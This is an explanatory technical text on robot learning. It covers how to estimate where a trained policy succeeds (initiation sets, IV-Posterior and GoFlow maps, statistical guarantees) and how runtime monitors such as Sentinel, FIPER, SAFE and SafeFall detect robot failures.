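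Their analysis suggests how to stop it. If the critic makes M updates for each update of the actor, the error that it passes on to the actor is at most about

β · c · qᴹ · e

where e is the critic's initial error, β is the actor's learning rate and c measures how strongly the critic affects the actor. The number q, which is less than 1, is the fraction of the error that remains after one critic update. If q is 0.9, then 90 per cent of the error reaches the actor when M = 1, but only 12 per cent when M = 20. The formula is an approximation that holds when the critic is already fairly close to the right estimates.

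On the hardware, the researchers updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates and reduced the actor's learning rate. All three robots then improved, whereas updating the actor as often as the critic made training unstable on all of them. It also helped to keep data from earlier experiments in the training mix, starting at half and gradually phasing them out. The Go1 and the race car also needed to run the original policy unchanged for 5 to 20 episodes, so that the critic had real data before any update. The arm learned well without this step. After about ten minutes, including resets, it lifted the cube almost every time.

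People still had to reset the robots after each episode and keep them safe. An arm can fail to grasp objects for ten minutes with little harm, but a 100 kg humanoid can't learn from falls as safely. Training on hardware also fits the policy to the conditions present, such as one gripper, one cube and one floor. As older data leave the training mix, the policy may get worse in conditions that the robot no longer meets. Earlier test results don't apply to the retrained weights, so an engineer who has retrained a robot on a dry floor has to test it on a wet floor again.

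## Can we work out in advance where a policy will succeed?

An engineer can learn much about where a policy works without understanding its network. The engineer runs the policy under many simulated conditions, records which attempts succeed, and fits a map of its competence region, the starting states and environment parameters in which it reliably succeeds. A robot can then use these maps to choose between two policies, or to decide to look more closely at an object before touching it. But a map covers only the conditions the engineer varied, and one published rule for choosing a policy from such maps can pick the worse policy.

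### Where may a skill start?

Planning programs have long attached a precondition to each action, a statement such as "the robot is holding the cup" that must be true before the action begins. In reinforcement learning, the options framework treats a whole skill as one action. Each skill has a policy, a stopping rule, and an initiation set. The initiation set contains the states where the skill may start, so it works like a precondition.

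A precondition can be true even when the skill would fail. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a planner records only whether a book is on the table. That may be enough for one task, but grasping the book also depends on whether the gripper can reach it.

Engineers can find the initiation set by trial instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one procedure, which is to start the skill in many states and label each start as positive if the robot reaches the goal within a time limit and negative otherwise. A classifier trained on these labels can then estimate the probability of success from other states. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the initiation set as

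I = {s : P(success | s) > T}

where the engineer chooses the threshold T, such as 0.9.

The critic's value estimates can't replace these trials, because the return they predict usually isn't a probability of success. Bagaria and colleagues therefore train a separate value function, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. This function estimates the probability of success, whatever reward was used to train the policy. The success predictors in *LISPR* (2020) are similar.

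Mapping the initiation set is harder while the policy is still learning. Old failures stay in the data after the policy has improved, and the robot never retries a state once the map excludes it. These problems disappear once the policy stops changing.

Physical trials are expensive, so it helps to choose them well. Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning*, taught a robot where its pouring skill works. They scored each pour by the share of the liquid that landed in the target container, minus the share they required, so a positive score meant success. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicted a score μ with standard deviation σ for every untested pour. The next pour to try was the one with the highest value of

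−|μ| + 1.96σ

A pour with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 gets −0.30, because the model already predicts with high confidence that it will work. One with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 gets 0.29, because it could fall on either side of the boundary. The robot therefore tries pours whose success is uncertain.

### One number for a whole skill

A planner may need a simpler summary than a map of where a policy succeeds. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) defines a skill's competence as its expected success rate when it starts within its initiation set. If a robot picks up a ball from the floor in 80 per cent of such attempts, the skill's competence is 0.8.

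Competence also depends on how the robot uses the skill, because it is an average over the states that the robot's tasks and plans lead to. If a warehouse starts to receive heavier boxes, the competence of a lifting skill may fall even if the policy stays the same. Kumar and colleagues assume that the success rate is the same everywhere in the initiation set, but acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. For example, how a robot holds an object can affect whether it manages to put it down.

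One robot decides which skill to practise by predicting how much practice would improve its competence at each skill and how much that improvement would help with its tasks. Practising the weakest skill can waste time. For example, in one task a ball rolls off a slanted table however carefully the robot places it, so the robot has to put a ring on the table first.

### Old records in a new kitchen

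A record of success in one place may not predict success in another. Li, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition*, tested this with a simulated mobile robot that had to open a drawer and then do a second task with the drawer's contents. In 12 unfamiliar settings, they reused a starting position that had worked well in earlier kitchens. The position was reliable in five of the 12 settings for one pair of tasks and in only one for another pair.

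They then accepted a position only if the robot succeeded in at least five of six new attempts, and this removed all the unreliable positions. Six attempts are still a rough test, because a position with a true success rate of 50 per cent would pass 11 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 70 per cent would pass 42 per cent. The test also left most settings without an acceptable position. When the robot kept searching, using the old records and the new results, it found a reliable position in five of the 12 settings for the harder pair of tasks, after 13 attempts on average. The old records therefore helped to choose which positions to try, but new attempts were needed to show which were reliable.

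### Mapping a policy with IV-Posterior

The classifiers above predict success from a given condition. IV-Posterior, the method of López-Guevara and colleagues, instead starts from a high reward and estimates which conditions probably produced it. Its output is a probability distribution q(s₀, ξ | r) over starting states s₀ and environment parameters ξ, given the reward r. They call this distribution a policy certificate, although it provides no guarantees.

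The method takes a finished policy and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of conditions (s₀, ξ) from a broad distribution, the prior. At first it is uniform over ranges that the engineer chooses.
2. Run the policy once under each set of conditions.
3. Record the conditions with the reward r.
4. Fit q to all the records so far, by minimising the average of −log q(s₀, ξ | r).
5. Set r to a high reward from the records, r*, and draw the next batch from q(s₀, ξ | r*).

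Each of the two puck policies made 7,500 attempts, in 15 rounds of 500. The later rounds concentrate on conditions where the policy tends to succeed, so the map becomes more detailed there. Setting r to 0 instead of 1 would show which conditions are typical of failures.

The distribution q is a normalising flow, which builds a complicated distribution by bending a simple one. It draws z from a normal distribution and passes it through an invertible function f, so that x = f(z). The density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f compresses it:

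log q(x) = log n(z) − log |det ∂f/∂z|

where n is the density of the normal distribution. With a single parameter and f(z) = 5 + 2z, the result is centred on 5, twice as wide and half as dense. In practice, f is a neural network, which can also receive the reward as an input. López-Guevara and colleagues use a type of flow that handles the parameters one after another, with each depending on the earlier ones. It can therefore represent a policy that moves heavy pucks only when friction is low, which a separate range for each parameter can't do.

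Repeated narrowing could exaggerate small differences in success rate. If each round treated the last result as its new prior, then after 15 rounds a condition with a 90 per cent success rate would have 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent, of the weight of one where the policy always succeeds. Automatic posterior transformation, the fitting procedure López-Guevara and colleagues chose, can correct for this if it keeps the original prior as its reference.

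An engineer can read directly from the maps which conditions affect a policy's success. After seven rounds, the maps of the two puck policies looked quite different. Picking up worked best with pucks of low to medium mass. Pushing worked best with short pucks, because tall ones hit an obstacle in the box. In another simulated test, a robot poured liquid from a cup. The map showed that the best place to grip the cup depended on where the cup was relative to the target container, while the cup's final angle hardly mattered.

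### Choosing between pushing and picking up

To choose a policy, the robot needs a belief β(s₀, ξ) about the conditions it may be facing. López-Guevara and colleagues choose the policy i with the highest value of

the average of log qᵢ(s₀, ξ | r*) over conditions drawn from β

The paper tests this rule only in simulation, with 1,000 randomly drawn beliefs about the puck, and repeats the test with different combinations of mass, size and friction. Choosing by the rule earned more reward on average than choosing at random, but the size of the gain is shown only in a graph.

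An example, which is not from the paper, shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose an object is equally likely to be light, medium or heavy. Policy A always succeeds. Policy B succeeds 90 per cent of the time with light objects and 1 per cent of the time with the others. The object is known to be light, so the robot should choose A.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate with a light object | 100% | 90% |
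| Success rate with a medium or heavy object | 100% | 1% |
| Overall success rate | 100% | 30.7% |
| q(light, given success) | 0.333 | 0.978 |
| Log of q | −1.10 | −0.02 |
| Log of overall success rate | 0 | −1.18 |
| Sum of the two logs | −1.10 | −1.20 |

A scores −1.10 and B scores −0.02, so the rule chooses B. If B succeeds, the object was almost certainly light, so q is high. A's success gives a low q because the object could have been any of the three. The rule therefore penalises A for also working with heavier objects.

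Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

q(ξ | success) = P(success | ξ) · p(ξ) / P(success)

The robot needs P(success | ξ), the success rate under the conditions it faces. But q also divides by P(success), the policy's overall success rate. Adding log P(success) to log q cancels the division, and A then scores higher, at −1.10 against −1.20. The prior p(ξ) doesn't affect the choice if both maps use the same one.

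Without the missing term, the map can't distinguish a good policy from a nearly useless one. A policy that succeeds a tenth as often as B with every object has exactly the same q as B, because the factor of ten cancels. The omission may not have affected the puck tests much, because the term makes little difference when two policies have similar overall success rates.

Even the corrected rule can choose the worse policy when the robot is unsure of an object's mass, because the rule averages the logs of success rates instead of the rates themselves. Suppose all three masses are equally likely. One policy always succeeds with light and medium objects but only once in 1,000 attempts with heavy ones, so it succeeds about two thirds of the time overall. A second policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time with every object. The average logs are −2.30 and −1.61, so the corrected rule chooses the second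 policy. To maximise the chance of success, the robot should use Bayes' rule to recover P(success | ξ) and average that over its belief about ξ.

Researchers now use the same kind of map for much larger policies. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) moved the cameras of a simulated arm and estimated how camera positions were distributed among successful attempts. For all the vision-language-action policies they analysed this way, successes clustered where the wrist camera was close to its normal position, while the external camera could move further. The maps don't show how often each policy succeeded, so it is good practice to report success rates alongside them, as Yang and colleagues do. With the wrist camera moved, π0.5 succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts and an older policy, π0, in 10 per cent.

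### Learning the map during training

IV-Posterior maps a policy after training, while GoFlow learns its distribution p(ξ) over training conditions along with the policy. Curtis and colleagues look for the policy π and the distribution p that maximise

average of J(π, ξ) over p + α · H(p) − β · D(p_old, p)

where J is the expected return. H(p) is the entropy, which is larger when p is more spread out. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved since the last update, and β here is a weight, not a belief. The return pulls p towards conditions the policy can handle, the entropy pushes it to cover more of the range, and the divergence keeps the training conditions from changing too abruptly.

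If the policy stopped improving and β were zero, the best distribution would be

p(ξ) proportional to exp(J(π, ξ) / α)

Suppose the return is 1 where the policy succeeds and 0 where it fails. With α = 0.5, training would draw a condition where the policy succeeds about 7.4 times as often as one where it fails. With α = 2, the ratio would be only about 1.6. The map therefore depends on both α and the policy.

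In each round, GoFlow draws conditions from p, which is again a normalising flow, and trains the policy on them with PPO. It then tests the policy on conditions drawn uniformly from the whole range and uses the results to update p. Without the uniform draws, p would be updated only from its own samples and could shrink around a few easy conditions, never covering the others.

Curtis and colleagues measure success by coverage, the share of the whole parameter range in which the policy's return exceeds a threshold J_T. They estimate it from 4,096 uniformly drawn conditions. The table gives the average over five training runs.

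| Task | Trained in one setting | Trained on the whole range | Best of three other learned distributions | GoFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 0.5% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Ant | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Quadcopter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Four-legged robot | 8.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 27.5% |
| Humanoid | 0.1% | 19.5% | 17.6% | 27.4% |
| Gear insertion | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

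The percentages are low because the researchers deliberately chose very wide ranges. The body of the four-legged robot, for example, could weigh up to 200 kilograms. In that task, training on the whole range did worse than training in one setting, presumably because most of the training took place in impossible conditions. GoFlow has the highest average in every row, but some of its leads are uncertain. Its average for gear insertion, for example, is 3.5 per cent, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points.

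They also tested the policies on a physical Franka arm that had to put a gear on a shaft while holding the gear up to 1 centimetre off centre. GoFlow's policy succeeded in nine of ten attempts, the policy trained on the whole range in six, and the one trained in a single setting in three. The difference between nine and six could easily be chance. But the policy that succeeded six times had a coverage of zero in simulation. Coverage depends on the range and the return threshold, so it is a poor guide to the success rate on a particular robot.

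### Looking closer before acting

A robot can use the trained flow to decide whether it knows enough to start. Curtis and colleagues combine the flow with the critic's value V(s, ξ), which they trust only where the flow's density is high, meaning in conditions that were common in training. The robot may start the skill if, under its belief,

P(V(s, ξ) > J_T and p(ξ) > ε) > η

where the engineer sets the thresholds J_T, ε and η. This is a precondition on the robot's belief instead of on the state of the world.

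Suppose η is 0.9 and a gear insertion works if the gear is within 1 centimetre of its assumed position along one axis. If the robot's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the probability that the gear is close enough is 68 per cent, so the robot should not start. If a closer look halves the standard deviation, the probability rises to 95 per cent and the robot can start.

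Curtis and colleagues demonstrate this with an assembly of three gears. Each gear has its own insertion policy, which uses position and touch but no camera. A separate vision program estimates a probability distribution over each gear's position and rotation. The yellow gear is the largest and the closest to the camera, so its estimated position is certain enough for the robot to insert it straight away. For the pink and blue gears, the planner first moves the camera closer.

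The closer look narrows the uncertainty about position but not about rotation, because a gear looks almost the same from many angles. The robot still inserts the gears successfully, and the flow is spread evenly over all rotations, which indicates that rotation doesn't affect success. If the robot had needed a precise estimate of everything before acting, it would never have stopped looking.

The robot may succeed less often than the threshold η suggests, because V > J_T means only that the expected return is high enough, and single attempts can still fail. If the robot succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts inside the permitted region and its belief puts 95 per cent of the probability there, the insertion could succeed only about 76 per cent of the time. A critic trained to predict success, like that of Bagaria and colleagues, would let us calculate the probability of success directly.

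### From estimates to guarantees

A formal guarantee proves that a policy works everywhere in some region, whereas neither kind of map comes with a limit on its error. For the balancing robot, we could calculate exactly which values of b each gain works for, because we had an equation for the next error. Control engineers do the same for starting states and call the result a region of attraction.

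Proofs of where a policy will succeed are rarely available for a neural network that controls a robot with many joints and contacts. They usually require a mathematical model or access to the policy's internals, and *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may sell its policy without revealing either. Even a valid proof applies only to the equations used to model the robot, which may not match the real machine.

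Engineers can sometimes prove something about the system around the policy, rather than the policy itself. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a learned policy only makes proposals to a controller. The controller provably keeps finding feasible plans and converges under nominal conditions, whatever the policy proposes. But the proof doesn't cover how often the controller uses the proposals or how good the results are, so the paper adds statistical bounds on both.

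A statistical guarantee needs only test runs. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Both criteria matter because one policy for a simulated four-legged robot completed its task in more than 98 per cent of episodes but broke the safety limit in more than 99 per cent.

Each policy was run for 10,000 episodes, and an upper bound on its failure rate was calculated using an exact method that also works when some episodes end in failure. A policy passed if the bound was at most 5 per cent. One policy for steering a simulated car failed in 4.6 per cent of episodes but was rejected because its bound was 5.1 per cent.

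To map where a policy is safe, the researchers repeated the test with nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, which gave nine upper bounds on the failure rate. Any of the nine could be wrong, so each must be set higher than a single bound would be to keep the same overall confidence. With no failures in n episodes, a single bound at 90 per cent confidence is about 2.3/n, while nine bounds that all hold with 90 per cent confidence are about 4.5/n each. In a navigation task, the best policy failed in about 3 per cent of episodes with noisy motors and in 68 per cent when its sensors were noisy too. The bounds apply only to the nine combinations tested, not to noise levels between them.

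A guarantee can also be valid but too loose to be useful. GS and colleagues use a bound on average reward that depends on the full range of possible rewards. Their navigation policy had an average reward of about 22, but the bound guaranteed only that the average would be at least −278. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true success rate but provides little insight.

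Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, bound the share of settings in which a policy performs well enough. This is close to GoFlow's coverage, but with a stated confidence. They draw n settings at random, run the policy m times in each, and calculate a lower bound on its performance in every setting. They then count how many of these bounds reach the required level. The final guarantee has the form

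P(J(π, ξ) ≥ B for a new setting ξ) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ

where B is the required performance. The calculation allows for two sources of error, since the engineer has seen only some of the settings and has only estimated the performance in each.

The number of settings limits the guarantee such a test can give. One example used 250 settings with 1,000 runs each and a confidence of 99 per cent. Even if the policy were good enough in all 250 and its performance were known exactly, the guarantee could cover at most about 98 per cent of new settings, because 0.98²⁵⁰ is roughly 0.01. More runs in the same settings wouldn't raise that limit.

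The guarantee also doesn't identify the settings in which the policy fails, so predicting whether it will work with a heavy puck still requires a map of those settings. It assumes that new settings come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave transfer from simulation to reality to future work.

A retrained policy normally needs new tests. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes how to carry a safety threshold over from one policy to the next by adding a margin based on how much the behaviour can have changed.

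### What the map leaves out

If the engineer leaves out a parameter, the map can be wrong without looking uncertain. Suppose the trials vary a puck's mass but always use a dry table. The map may show that pushing works up to a mass of 15, with no sign that it fails on a wet table. If the table was wet in half of the trials but nobody recorded it, the map might show a 50 per cent success rate for a puck that always moves on a dry table and never on a wet one.

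Errors in the simulator have a similar effect. If simulated rubber grips better than real rubber, every boundary on the map that depends on friction is in the wrong place. A few physical trials near a boundary would test the map better than many in the middle of the region, where the policy would probably succeed even if the boundary were wrong.

Curtis and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses in GoFlow's precondition. The critic's values aren't calibrated in conditions that training rarely covered, and removing the density threshold ε would require a good estimate of the critic's uncertainty. Engineers have to tune the thresholds by hand for each task. A value of ε doesn't carry over between tasks, because density depends on the units and the number of parameters. For example, measuring a gear's position on the table in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 10,000.

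Finally, even a perfect map helps only to the extent that the robot knows where it is on the map. The gear robot could improve its estimate by looking more closely, because position is visible. Mass and friction usually aren't, so a robot that wrongly believes a puck is light will choose the wrong policy even if its map is accurate.

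## Can a robot notice that its policy is failing?

Even an accurate map of where a policy works can't show that the floor has become wet halfway through a run, so engineers use a runtime monitor. This program tracks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. In tests, the best monitors catch more than nine in ten failures. However, researchers built most of them for robot arms that learned from demonstrations, and many alarms come only after something has gone wrong. An arm can often still pause, but a walking robot may hit the ground within half a second.

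### What a monitor can measure

| Signal | Possible warning | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Images or joint readings differ from those in successful attempts | Failures that begin in a familiar-looking scene |
| Actions | The planned movement keeps changing | A policy that steadily does the wrong thing |
| Value estimate | The expected return drops | Trouble in conditions the critic never met in training |
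| Internal activations | The network's activity resembles that of earlier failures | New kinds of failure, and causes the network doesn't represent |
| Task progress | The task is taking too long | Fast failures, such as a fall |

When a policy keeps pushing a puck that is too heavy to move, most of these signals can look normal. The image is familiar and the action is steady, so only a check on progress would reveal the problem.

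A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and treat everything unfamiliar as a failure. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested monitors on two simulated mobile robots that had to close a box together. With boxes of unusual sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts. Three monitors compared the current images with images from earlier successes, and all three raised an alarm in every successful attempt with the unusual boxes. With ordinary boxes, the policy failed in 9 per cent of attempts, and one of the three monitors caught only a quarter of those failures. That monitor had evidently learned to recognise unusual boxes rather than to predict failure.

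### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm is an alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded, and a missed failure is a failed attempt without an alarm. The lead time is how long before the failure the alarm comes. If the alarm comes after the failure has begun, researchers report the delay instead.

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

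The AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the meaning of an alarm does. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 3 per cent of successful attempts, and the policy fails once in 100 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, there are

- 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 99
- 9,900 successes, of which 297 set off a false alarm.

Only one alarm in four signals a real failure. If the policy improves and fails once in 1,000 attempts, about 3 per cent of alarms are real, although the monitor is as good as before. Tests usually include many failures, often because researchers provoke them. In a test with equal numbers of failures and successes, 97 per cent of this monitor's alarms would be real.

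### Checking whether the plan keeps changing

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, combines two of the signals in the table. It watches policies that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Two successive plans overlap in time, so the monitor can compare what they propose for the same moments. A single pair of plans could differ for a good reason, for example because the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The monitor therefore samples many plans each time and measures the distance D between the two distributions. Its score is the running total

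η = D(plans 1, plans 2) + D(plans 2, plans 3) + …

Agia sets the threshold so that about 95 per cent of a set of successful attempts score below it. This is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent if new successful attempts come from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, and it may not hold once conditions change, when monitoring matters most.

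In the box-closing task, this score caught 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 6 per cent of successful attempts. It caught only 44 per cent of failures in tests designed to make the robots stall or drift off without changing their plans. To catch more of these failures, Sentinel's second part gives a vision-language model a video of the attempt, the task and the time limit, and asks it whether the robot is making progress. Together the two parts caught 93 per cent of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it can't help with failures that need a faster response.

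In tests on a physical robot pushing a chair, the Sentinel monitor detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. This is encouraging, but a monitor that misses one failure in four could still detect ten in a row by chance.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also unusually uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses a network trained to copy the outputs of another, random network on observations from successful attempts. The copy is less accurate on observations unlike those, so a large error indicates unfamiliarity. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans from the policy and computes their entropy.

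Across five tasks, two of them on physical robots, FIPER caught 91 per cent of failures but raised false alarms in 35 per cent of successful attempts. If a policy failed once in 100 attempts, fewer than 3 per cent of these alarms would signal real failures. When either signal could trigger an alarm by itself, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successes. With a more cautious threshold, it flagged only 16 per cent of successes but caught 72 per cent of failures. Römer and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms for the cautious threshold, but the bound doesn't apply to the threshold that caught 91 per cent of failures.

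They also found that running totals, like Sentinel's, tend to detect failures late. Failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals end up higher even if nothing distinguishes the two kinds of attempt early on.

### Reading the failure from inside the network

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from the activations in the last layer of a vision-language-action policy. The network learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks. It is then tested on tasks it hasn't seen, because a general-purpose robot will often get new instructions and nobody can collect failures for each one. Over four combinations of policy and simulator, the better of two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

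Sentinel's consistency score, one of those alternatives, reached 0.85 on new tasks with the policy π0-FAST but only 0.48, about chance, with π0 in the same simulator. It was computed from only ten sampled plans per step, far fewer than in its original tests, because large policies are slow to sample. Still, a monitor that works well for one policy needs new tests before it is used with another.

SAFE's score doesn't show what is going wrong. MIND, a method by Ahmed and colleagues, tries to detect and explain failures using the same features, which come from a sparse autoencoder fitted to the policy's activations. Features are named after concepts from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next". To give a feature its name, a concept must be true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is active, and the feature must be active at least 5 per cent of the time when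 the concept is true. The name must also hold on new episodes. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one it covers most completely.

For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. These numbers form a list z, and the alarm score s is a weighted sum of them. The difference between this score and that of an average successful frame therefore splits exactly into parts:

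s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

where the bars mark averages over successful frames. Adding up the parts that belong to one concept gives its share of the alarm. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 per cent of the alarm, and no feature for a grasped bowl ever became active. An engineer would start by asking why the gripper closed too early.

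Ahmed and colleagues' most impressive result is for the policy π0.5. They moved and rotated the objects in simulated tasks to make it fail more often, then compared their monitor with one that used the raw activations on 77 failures and 88 successes.

| | Named features | Raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures caught | 99% | 95% |
| Successful attempts with a false alarm | 3% | 6% |
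| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The difference in AUROC is well within the margin of error, and false alarms fell only from five attempts to three. The main achievement is that naming the features did not reduce accuracy. But for π0.5 the researchers computed the score with decision trees instead of a weighted sum, so the exact split into causes doesn't apply to this result. On three sets of tasks with OpenVLA, the named features had AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00, about the same as the raw activations.

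The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned each record into a short diagnosis, but identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A feature's name also doesn't show what the feature does to the robot. When the researchers artificially activated a π0.5 feature named for movement in one direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 per cent.

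On a physical arm, the main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 for one task and 0.60 for another, and neither was distinguishable from chance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so the recordings captured little of each failure. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenVLA's longer failures were much easier to detect even with equally few attempts, so longer recordings would probably help more than a larger number of short ones.

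### Watching a robot that walks

Sentinel, FIPER, SAFE and MIND were developed for policies that learned mainly by imitation, and some of the signals they use are not available from a typical walking policy. Such a policy outputs joint targets only for the present moment, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. Learning from activations, as SAFE does, could also work for walking policies, but SAFE tested this only on tasks in which robots handle objects.

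Monitors for walking robots usually predict falls from the robot's motion. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, built such a monitor for a trained walking controller on the Unitree G1 humanoid. They simulated about 82,000 falls using pushes, slips, trips, delays, noisy sensors and altered physics, often in combination. They trained a small recurrent network to use the body's tilt and rotation and the joints' angles and speeds to classify each moment as safe or falling.

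It isn't obvious when a stumble becomes a fall. Meng and colleagues labelled the first two thirds of each run safe and the last moments before impact falling, and left the part in between out of the training. The length of the "falling" part controls the trade-off between lead time and false alarms:

| Part labelled as falling | Stable moments misclassified | Average lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
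| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Whole last third, with nothing left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

The error rate of 0.06 per cent is per prediction, and the network makes 50 predictions a second. If errors were equally common in ordinary walking, there would be almost two a minute. They are probably much rarer, because the test runs involved heavy disturbances, and gentle pushes caused no false alarms on the physical robot. A rate per hour of normal walking would be more useful to operators.

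The network needed retraining for a controller with a different gait. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) had already pointed out that a robot's normal postures vary so much between tasks that one fall detector can hardly suit all its controllers.

A value estimate can also work as a monitor if it predicts falls instead of return. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains such an estimate for a walking humanoid. The monitor predicted every fall in its tests, and under the most severe pushes it predicted falls with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. The robot fell less often when it switched to a balancing policy after an alarm, especially when the walking policy had noisy and interrupted sensor readings.

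### Learning when to stop

All these monitors need examples of success or failure to set their thresholds, and none guarantees good behaviour after a change in physics. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove a guarantee for policies that imitate an expert and can stop partway through an attempt. Their method, SeqRejectron, uses the fact that many policies can fit the same demonstrations. Where these policies disagree, the demonstrations don't show what the expert would do.

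For the balancing robot, the rule u = −x and a version that caps the action at 0.1 both fit demonstrations that stay within 0.1 of balance. After a large push, the capped version reacts too weakly. The robot stops because the two policies now give different actions.

SeqRejectron runs one policy and uses a small set of others, called validators, to check it. Choosing the validators requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, which show the states but not the actions. For policies that choose actions partly at random, SeqRejectron adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

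The guarantee has two parts. The policy rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one its expected cost up to the point where it stops is close to the expert's. It is distribution-free, which means that it assumes nothing about how the physics has changed. With n recordings from each environment and N candidate policies, none of which acts at random, both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the largest possible cost) are at most

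6 · √(6k · log N / n)

where k depends on the desired confidence and is 7 for 95 per cent. With 1,000 candidate policies, bringing this bound down to 10 per cent takes about a million recordings from each environment.

The result also assumes that there are recordings of an expert in the new conditions, which may not exist before the robot has to work there. The basic version assumes that the expert is one of the candidate policies, although Goel and colleagues also prove a weaker version without this. Nothing limits how often the policy stops in the new environment, so after a large change it might stop in almost every attempt. A policy that matches the expert can still fall if the expert also falls.

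The experiments used only 30 demonstrations and an approximate version of the method. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. Goel and colleagues measured how much these handovers closed the gap in return between the imitator and the expert. With a pendulum 40 per cent heavier than in training, they closed 99.8 per cent of the gap. With a simulated two-legged walker whose motors had only 40 per cent of their normal torque, they closed 51 per cent, and the walker's policy stopped in fewer than 2 per cent of normal episodes. The experts had learned by reinforcement learning in both normal and altered conditions.

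The method handled smaller changes less well. When the motors ran at 60 per cent or there was wind, it closed only 11 to 14 per cent of the walker's gap. After a single shove it closed none of the gap, because the states that followed looked like those in training. A simpler rule that stops when enough candidate policies disagree did about as well outside the pendulum task.

### After the alarm

Goel and colleagues assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty. This is often nearly true for a robot arm, because it can pause until a person arrives. A legged robot that freezes while running will probably fall, so it needs a fallback controller and enough time to switch to it.

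With b = 1 and actions limited to between −1 and 1, the balancing robot can recover from errors of up to 5. Suppose a fault makes its policy start outputting 0 when the error is 3. Over the next three steps, the error grows to 3.6, 4.32 and 5.18. A fallback controller can still save the robot at 4.32, but not at 5.18. To avoid false alarms, MIND raises an alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. A monitor with the same rule would raise its alarm here at 5.18, too late for the fallback controller to save the robot.

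The deadline therefore depends on what the fallback can do. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a particular stopping controller could still bring the robot to a safe halt. The network's predictions describe a competence region for the fallback rather than the main policy, with the same weaknesses as any other competence region. If the main policy is failing because the motors are weak, the fallback may fail too.

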